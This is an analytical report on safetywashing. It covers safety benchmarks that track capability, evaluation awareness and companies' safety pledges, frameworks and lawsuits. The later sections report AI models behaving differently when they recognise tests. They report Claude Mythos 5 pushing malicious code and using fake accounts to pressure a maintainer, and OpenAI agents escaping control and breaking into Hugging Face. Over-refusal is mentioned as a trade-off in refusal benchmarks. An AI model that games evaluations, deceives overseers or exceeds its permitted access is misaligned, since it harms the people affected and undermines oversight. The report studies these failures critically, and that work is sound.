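| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
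| Calibration | RMS calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Fixed adversarial examples | ANLI | Understanding sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Dynamic attacks | GCG | Withstanding strings of text optimised to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| Weaponisation risk | WMDP, biology | Not knowing hazardous biology | −87.5% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capabilities score.

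MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward the kind of answers that people prefer, as human-feedback training does, so it is unsurprising that scores rise with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks serve the same purpose as capability benchmarks. They add that if dangerous alignment failures will persist in more capable models, as many researchers fear, current alignment benchmarks do not measure them.

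The name of a research area did not reliably predict how its benchmark scores related to capability. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern a model's morals, but more capable models did better on ETHICS and worse on the sycophancy test. One possible reason is that ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while the sycophancy test examines how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring how scores relate to capability.

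Some tests of resistance to attack also tracked general capability, while others did not. ANLI, which uses text, and ImageNet-A, which uses images, are fixed collections of examples that fooled earlier models. They may once have measured something distinct, but newer models handle the examples about as well as their general ability predicts. For vision models, ImageNet-A scores had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image recognition. More capable models were no better at resisting attacks that a program generates, such as GCG. Hendrycks, who led the project's framing, had helped to create both ETHICS and ImageNet-A, so the results did not always favour the researchers' own work.

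A single figure for a benchmark can also hide large differences within it. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up statements, the correlation was 18.4% for question answering but 89.2% for dialogue. Correlations also differed by type of model. On three jailbreak tests, which measure whether a model can be persuaded to ignore its safeguards, they ranged from −28% to −43% for chat models and from −61% to −79% for base models. Base models have not been trained to refuse requests, which probably explains why their ability to cause harm follows their general ability more closely.

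### When weak models look safe

Strong negative correlations mean something different from low ones. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons or carry out attacks, and Ren and colleagues counted wrong answers as safer. More capable models know more, so they get lower safety scores. These scores therefore track capability very closely, but in reverse.

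Ren and colleagues conclude that developers are unlikely to use such a benchmark for safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. This is right for a company with a new frontier model. However, someone with a weak model can get an excellent score without any safety work, because the model lacks knowledge.

AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, has a related weakness. Its score does not distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails. The benchmark gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and rates it as safer the fewer grading criteria it meets. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B got the highest safety score, but it answered only 30% of GPQA's questions correctly. Some of this apparent safety may be incompetence, though that is not the whole explanation, because a few other weak models had some of the worst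 scores.

### The same test can isolate safety or hide it

Whether a calibration benchmark tracks capability can depend heavily on the metric. One common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, better Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for another metric, root mean squared (RMS) calibration error.

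The difference comes from a second ingredient in the Brier score. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, then in a simple case with right and wrong answers

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, whatever confidence it states.

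A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model that claims 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score of 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Anyone who read the Brier score as a measure of calibration would wrongly conclude that the second model is better calibrated. RMS calibration error, the square root of the first term in each sum, is 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

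Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. If a method changes only the model's stated confidence, not its answers, the second term should barely move, and any improvement will come from calibration. The score can be misleading when used to judge a new model, because the second term may change too.

Even for RMS calibration error, the correlation was not always below the 40% line. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9% for chat models, but this fell to −7.0% after a standard adjustment to the models' confidence. Researchers cannot assume that a metric that works on one set of questions will work on another.

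### Testing a method while holding capability fixed

A capabilities correlation describes differences between models and does not show what a particular intervention did to one of them. Take model R from the worked example. Its developers train it to stop repeating popular myths, and its score on the misconceptions quiz rises from 40 to 52. If its capabilities score remains at 0.2, they have a good case for differential safety progress, even though the quiz has a capabilities correlation of 90%. If its capabilities score has risen to 1.6, R's improvement may have nothing to do with the developers' work on myths, because model S has the same capabilities score and already gets 58 on the quiz.

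The correlation may not even reflect an effect of capability. The richest developers might train the most capable models and also spend the most on safety. Safety scores would then rise with capability across models, even if making a given model more capable would not make it safer. Conversely, capability might improve safety scores, but the correlation would not show it if the developers of the strongest models neglected some form of safety training.

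Researchers can avoid these problems by applying the safety method to one of two copies of a model and then comparing the two. If the treated copy is safer but equally capable, the safety gain is unlikely to be a by-product of capability.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep following a rule requiring such tests. Early research on whether vision models could cope with blurred or noisy images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Researchers who study how models detect unfamiliar inputs do commonly hold the model constant. But once a benchmark that correlates with capability becomes popular, researchers face strong pressure to raise scores by using a better model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer benchmarks designed to be insensitive to capability.

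That worry about how people will use benchmarks is reasonable, but the correlation cannot replace the experiment. A research team with a new safety method can usually test a model before and after applying it, and should be expected to. A company releasing a new generation of models has changed too many things at once for that test. The best available check may then be whether the new model is safer than other models' scores would predict from its capability.

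### A low correlation does not make a good benchmark

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality. For example, a test that gave each model a random score would be useless, but its scores would have almost no correlation with capability in a large enough sample. Later research gives less artificial examples.

R-Judge shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each is unsafe. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the answers. One is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly clears. A model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score. Balanced accuracy is more sensible because it gives equal weight to recognising harmless and unsafe records, so the same model would get only 50%. But specificity looks more promising by Ren and colleagues' standard, because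 its correlation with MMLU was only 16%, compared with 71% for balanced accuracy.

R-Judge's official metric, F1, has the opposite fault. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, even though they all distinguished some safe records from unsafe ones.

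Refusal benchmarks have a similar problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that models that scored better at refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on tests of over-refusal, which penalise refusing harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it more cautious about everything.

Desai and colleagues also checked whether safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing ranked models in a similar order. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often weak and sometimes negative. They caution that this doesn't necessarily make the tests bad, because a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts. Still, a good result on one bias test is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. In some cases, the format of a test affected the rankings more than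 its subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly, even when they measured different concepts.

Other reviews have found faults that correlations with capability would not reveal. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and argue that many need a better account of how their scores relate to real-world risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that fixed tests miss harms that develop over a long exchange between a person and a model, and proposes measuring how much the model increases what a malicious person can do. Such a test might well correlate with capability, since a more capable model can help more, but it would measure something closer to the harm people want to prevent.

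### Do the findings hold for newer models?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* is the closest successor to the 2024 study. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings. They grouped benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared rankings within and between groups, instead of using a single capabilities score.

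These results support Ren and colleagues' main concern. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capability benchmarks than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The patterns were similar for models released before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that Ren and colleagues' finding was specific to one generation of models.

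Models' accuracy on BBQ, the test of stereotypes that Google DeepMind had misused, matched their performance on reasoning benchmarks better than on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

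Some safety tests do measure something separate from capability. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, agreed much better with the other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of capability benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also found that safety on AgentHarm still had a 72% correlation with resistance to jailbreaks after they adjusted for the models' scores on MMLU and GPQA. The estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 17% to 97%, and both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, but the result suggests that they share something that knowledge does not explain.

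### Using correlated benchmarks responsibly

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its capabilities correlation. They also want researchers to design benchmarks with low correlations, and they ask developers not to claim improved safety without differential progress. They add that developers should check the correlations regularly because training methods change. The first recommendation has become easier to follow since Desai and colleagues published their models' answers and scores. The creators of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings.

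Their advice to set aside problems that more capable models will probably solve anyway depends on the trend continuing. A correlation among 2024 models does not guarantee that a safety property will keep improving in far more capable models, or that it will improve before those models are in use.

A safety benchmark that correlates with capability can still help a hospital choose between two models. The hospital needs to know which model gives fewer dangerous answers today, and it makes no difference to a patient whether that model is safer because of special training or because it knows more medicine. But the better model's score doesn't prove that its developer has made progress on safety.

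### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that models behave the same in tests as they do elsewhere. This assumption has become harder to defend because capable models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes this ability from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model with high awareness and high invariance would not be a problem for evaluators.

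Without invariance, awareness can inflate a safety score. The rate of misconduct that evaluators observe is

*r* × *m*ₜ + (1 − *r*) × *m*ᵤ

where *r* is the share of tests that the model recognises, *m*ₜ is its rate of misconduct when it recognises a test, and *m*ᵤ is the rate when it does not. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 20% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators will see misconduct in 10% of them. Its successor behaves just as badly in ordinary use but recognises 95% of tests, so evaluators see misconduct in only 1%. If the safety score is the share of tests without misconduct, it has risen from 90% to 99%, although users are no safer.

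In this example, the better score comes entirely from a gain in one capability, spotting tests. A benchmark's capabilities correlation could rise from low to high in this way. Before-and-after tests are vulnerable too, since a safety method might teach a model to recognise tests without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published evidence about recent models on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure measures how often the question came up in the model's reasoning, not how often the model decided it was being tested or whether it then behaved differently. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill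 and colleagues, 2026), concludes more generally that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who counted only explicit statements would have missed most of the cases in which the model recognised a test.

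Anthropic has examined models' internal activity to look for effects of test awareness on behaviour. Investigators reviewed transcripts of its automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored how strongly a model's awareness of a test was connected to what it did. The judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice or action in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, and in 36%, 35% and 32% of the transcripts from three other Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Some of those choices may have had little to do with safety.

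Awareness can also make a model behave worse, so its effect could go in either direction. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. That answer could have earned credit on a test of moral knowledge.

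XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might come from better training, or the newer models might have recognised the evaluation. The safety scores fit both explanations, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

Researchers could check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one as close as possible to ordinary work. A large difference in behaviour would show that the usual score was unreliable. A small difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that more capable models are also likely to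 be better at hiding their awareness of being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good conduct deserves less weight then, because a model that behaves well only in tests would do the same.

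## Company safety claims compared with company conduct

Benchmark scores can show whether a model's safety improved more than its capabilities would predict. But companies also make safety claims about their own conduct, such as promises to devote resources to safety research, to stop if a model becomes too dangerous, or to test it properly before release. Outsiders usually have to rely on leaks, policy documents and court filings to check these claims.

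### Four questions about a claim

An accusation of safetywashing is easier to assess if the accuser answers four questions. The accuser can answer part of each from documents, but usually has to infer the rest.

| Question | What documents can show | What people often have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company say about safety? | The wording of announcements, policies and advertisements | What the audience took the words to mean |
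| What capability work did the claim accompany? | Model releases, test scores, records of compute | Whether the work would have happened without the safety claim |
| What did the company leave out? | Internal records, testimony, later admissions | Whether it left this out on purpose |
| What did the company gain? | Sales, investment, changes to proposed laws | How much of the gain came from the claim |

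The imagined company announced a larger, more truthful model as a safety advance. It claimed credit for an improvement that came from ordinary scaling, left out that the improvement was predictable, and gained a reputation for safety at no extra cost. The better reputation alone would be weak evidence of safetywashing, since an honest claim can also win customers.

Accusations of safetywashing often mix in two other complaints, that a company broke a specific commitment or that its promise was too vague for anyone to tell whether the company kept it. Safetywashing in the strict sense requires a safety claim that hides capability work or passes it off as safety work. A company that openly cancelled all its safety research to save money might break several promises, but it would not be safetywashing.

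### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control future AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". By May 2024, both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had announced that they were leaving. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, within the company.

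Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to 20%. About six people familiar with its work said that it got far less in OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets. Senior managers also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Most of these sources said that the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. One said that the team had been short of compute from the start.

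The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and nobody has published compute records that would confirm the figures. Leike confirmed part of the story under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, as Fortune (2024) reported, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities.

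The pledge was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of compute a year. The source's three possible readings would then give the team very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
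| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

On the last reading, a team that received 1 unit in its first year would have been on schedule. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2% of compute. The summary does not specify whether this was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of a larger later total. After OpenAI disbanded the team, it could keep the pledge on any reading only by giving the compute to others doing the same work.

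OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had replied publicly to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This may have been a sincere change of strategy, but it does not explain why managers had turned down the requests. It would also bring safety work closer to product development, making the two harder for outsiders to tell apart.

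OpenAI's compute pledge and the disbanding of the team are well documented, and several consistent accounts describe the compute shortage. Where the compute went instead is largely inferred from Leike's remark about products. The benefit to OpenAI is also largely an inference, though it may have gained recruits and public trust. Its leaders might have made the pledge because they believed in the research, because their safety researchers wanted it, or for publicity.

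On this evidence, OpenAI broke a vaguely worded promise. Safetywashing in the strict sense would require something more, such as OpenAI counting work on commercial models towards the 20%, which Kahn's sources did not allege. The team did produce safety research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

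### What safety frameworks commit companies to

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that describe how a company will identify and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will add if a model has them. Two studies from 2025 examined how much these documents require companies to do.

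*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. It first compares the risks the framework covers with 24 categories that MIT researchers compiled from the literature. OpenAI prioritised testing for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity risks and AI self-improvement, which touch on only a few of those categories. The paper then classifies how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI's leaders, its internal safety advisers and a committee of its board towards each action. A "demand" leaves them no way to avoid the action, a "request" leaves them a way, and "allow" is weaker still.

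Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluations but doesn't require any. Internal advisers recommend safeguards, but the chief executive or a chosen delegate can reject the recommendations or decide without them. A board committee oversees those decisions. Coggins and colleagues also say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads this committee, but that claim appears to be out of date, since OpenAI announced in September 2024 that he was leaving it.

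The finding that OpenAI demands nothing of itself is less damning than it sounds, because Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being "nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of any voluntary policy. Their claim that OpenAI encourages the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm is also questionable. OpenAI said it had removed the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its decisions. Requiring no special safeguards at a given level of risk permits a release, but calling this encouragement is a stretch. The chief executive's power to overrule the advisers is stronger evidence because it is written in the framework itself.

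A broader study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The study also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

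| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column helps answer the objection that the criteria are too demanding for a young industry. Any of these companies could have scored three times the median by copying commitments that its competitors had already made. The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%.

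Most of the companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measured the risk from their models against what competitors had already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

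These scores describe documents, and a company might be more careful than its framework requires or ignore a framework that scores well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. Their standard came from an earlier proposal by Campos and others, and Campos also helped apply it. They published the reasons for every score, which gives some protection against bias because readers can dispute particular judgements.

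Most of what the two studies found falls into the category of vague promises. The wording and its gaps are documented, and so is the capability work, since these companies were training and selling frontier models throughout. It is less certain what the companies gained. Coggins and colleagues suggest that voluntary frameworks may help companies avoid outside regulation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible wording may be sensible when nobody knows which safeguards will work.

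Vague wording in a safety framework can reduce a company's legal risk. In California, a company can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to pause when a model passes a specific test takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by promising to "consider" pausing. A framework becomes part of safetywashing in the strict sense only when a company uses it to present a more capable model as a safer one, for example by announcing that the model "meets our safety framework" when the framework would have allowed almost any release.

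### Anthropic's argument for building frontier models

Anthropic has argued since its early years that powerful AI is probably coming whether or not Anthropic helps build it, so it is better for developers who worry about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company adds that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them, and that selling the models pays for this research. It also argues that a leading company can develop safeguards that competitors copy, and that governments are more likely to listen to its advice.

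This argument assumes that other companies would build equally capable models just as quickly if Anthropic did not exist, though they might move more slowly with one fewer competitor. It also assumes that the safety research needs Anthropic's newest model, though an older one might be enough, as Hendrycks and Mazeika argued for many problems. Finally, it assumes that Anthropic would act more cautiously than its competitors at a dangerous moment, when it would have the most to lose by being cautious.

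In a policy introduced in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Anthropic said that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It had hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, but they had done so more slowly than the models had improved. It also argued that a single company could not realistically achieve some of the safeguards that the most dangerous models would require. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and included published safety goals and regular risk reports.

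Critics such as Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute saw Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to stop as a surrender to competition. The promise had been valuable because it applied even if nobody else stopped. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the problem. But a company that believes its promise would make the world more dangerous has a reason to withdraw it, and doing so openly is more honest than waiting to break it. Whether Anthropic's reasoning is right depends on how much competitors would gain if it stopped, which nobody has measured. Regular risk reports are a weaker substitute for the promise, but they could be informative if outside evaluators working inside the company can check them.

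On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more critics accused it of misrepresenting itself. The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the MisAnthropic Statement. The signatories said that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (systems that build more capable versions of themselves) "yet races to build it first". They also cited the February policy change. The center contrasted Anthropic's "safety" branding with its "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI.

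The signatories included winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, signed, and so did "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Such a mixed group shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but signatories who want AI to speed up are unlikely to agree with those who want it to slow down on what the company should have done instead.

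The company's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the center's newsletter. How much of that money came from the company's reputation for safety can only be inferred. Investors may have cared mainly about its models and revenue.

The accusation is weakest on the question of what Anthropic left out. In a document for investors dated 10 November, Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites this warning, along with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". The company is therefore not hiding that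 it does capability work, or that the work is dangerous. Someone who rejects the frontier argument can still say that Anthropic is wrong to present this work as good for safety, but that dispute is about whether an openly stated argument is correct, and evidence of concealment would not settle it.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, credits Anthropic with bold stands, some to its own disadvantage, and with a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. The word "safetywashing" does not capture this view well. A company can truthfully claim to be safer than its competitors without being safe, and a reader who hears only the word "safety" could easily confuse the two.

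### Lawsuits over safety claims

On 14 October 2026, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their two main allegations, according to *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, are that ChatGPT harmed users, including teenagers, by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging suicide or violence, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit.

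The states rely on consumer protection law. These laws vary, but a state usually has to show that a company's statements or omissions were likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, and often does not have to prove intent to deceive. Nebraska is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The state argues that OpenAI led the public to believe that ChatGPT was "a safe tool that puts safety first".

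Other states have brought similar cases. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both OpenAI and Altman as defendants. Among other things, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

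No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were "industry-leading", that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and the Associated Press noted that all of the alleged incidents may have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses technology for children, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The cases might end without a ruling on the facts. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims from nearly every state about social media and teenagers.

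The states mainly allege that a company described its product as safer than it was. Even if they prove everything, most of their claims would not amount to safetywashing in the strict sense, which is presenting capability work as safety work.

California's case, filed in November, concerns capability work more directly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about the July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.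 It also says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which in state law covers misleading business practices. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarises the case as one about deceptive safety claims and dangerous development. The attack is well documented, but the court must decide what OpenAI knew beforehand and whether its assurances were misleading.

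If California is right, OpenAI's assurances made the development of more capable models look safer than it was. Of these cases, this one is closest to safetywashing in the strict sense, because the alleged omission concerned capability work. But the public knew that OpenAI was developing such models, and the state alleges that the company hid how dangerously it tested them, not that it called the development safety research.

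The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups took nearly the opposite approach when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. They accept the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk and use them as evidence that the companies know their products are dangerous. A company can therefore be sued over its warnings as well as its reassurances. Frank warnings make deception harder to prove, but they also make it harder for a company to argue later that it could not have foreseen the harm.

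### Costly delays and restricted releases

A company that used safety only as publicity would avoid safety measures that seriously hurt its business, so delays that do so are evidence against the charge of safetywashing. Anthropic had trained the first version of its model Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for research and did not release it until March 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and won a lead in the consumer market. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. That delay is weaker evidence if, as daily.dev reports from the *New Yorker* investigation, board members found the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete.

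Anthropic announced a more recent restriction on 30 November 2026, twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports, from an essay by Amodei, that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The decision could be expensive, because a company that has just sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion has strong reasons to keep releasing products. It also suggests that Anthropic is still willing to hold back alone in some ways, despite the reasons it gave in February.

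The more the pause costs Anthropic, the stronger this evidence is. A few weeks without a new model would cost little if Anthropic's existing models were still the best available, or if it lacked the chips to serve more customers. It would cost more if competitors released better models and customers left. To estimate the cost, outsiders could check whether Anthropic lost sales and whether it had a finished model it could have sold.

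A pause on general release protects the public from misuse of the new models, but it does not by itself stop a company from training more capable ones and using them internally. The company could lose sales and still advance its capabilities, especially if it used the unreleased models for AI research.

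## Why exemptions for safety work invite relabelling

A company can use its best model for research without putting it on the market, so a government that wants to slow AI development has to limit research too. It must then decide how to treat safety research, which uses the same chips, models and often people as capability research. Lawmakers can exempt safety research from the limit, but this gives companies a strong new reason to describe capability work as safety work.

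### The call for pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked for the means to do this. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The employees warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. By September, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fortune (2026).

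Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back.

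According to the letter, society might need extra time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Much of the benefit of pacing therefore depends on safety work continuing while capability work slows. The letter doesn't explain how a rule could tell safety work from capability work.

### How a limit changes the value of a label

When nothing limits capability work, a company that calls such work "safety" gains mainly in reputation. Under a limit that exempts safety work, the company also benefits more directly, because the chip-hours it reports as safety work don't count against its fixed allowance. Once the allowance has run out, a project can go ahead only if it is labelled as safety work, so a stricter limit makes the label more valuable.

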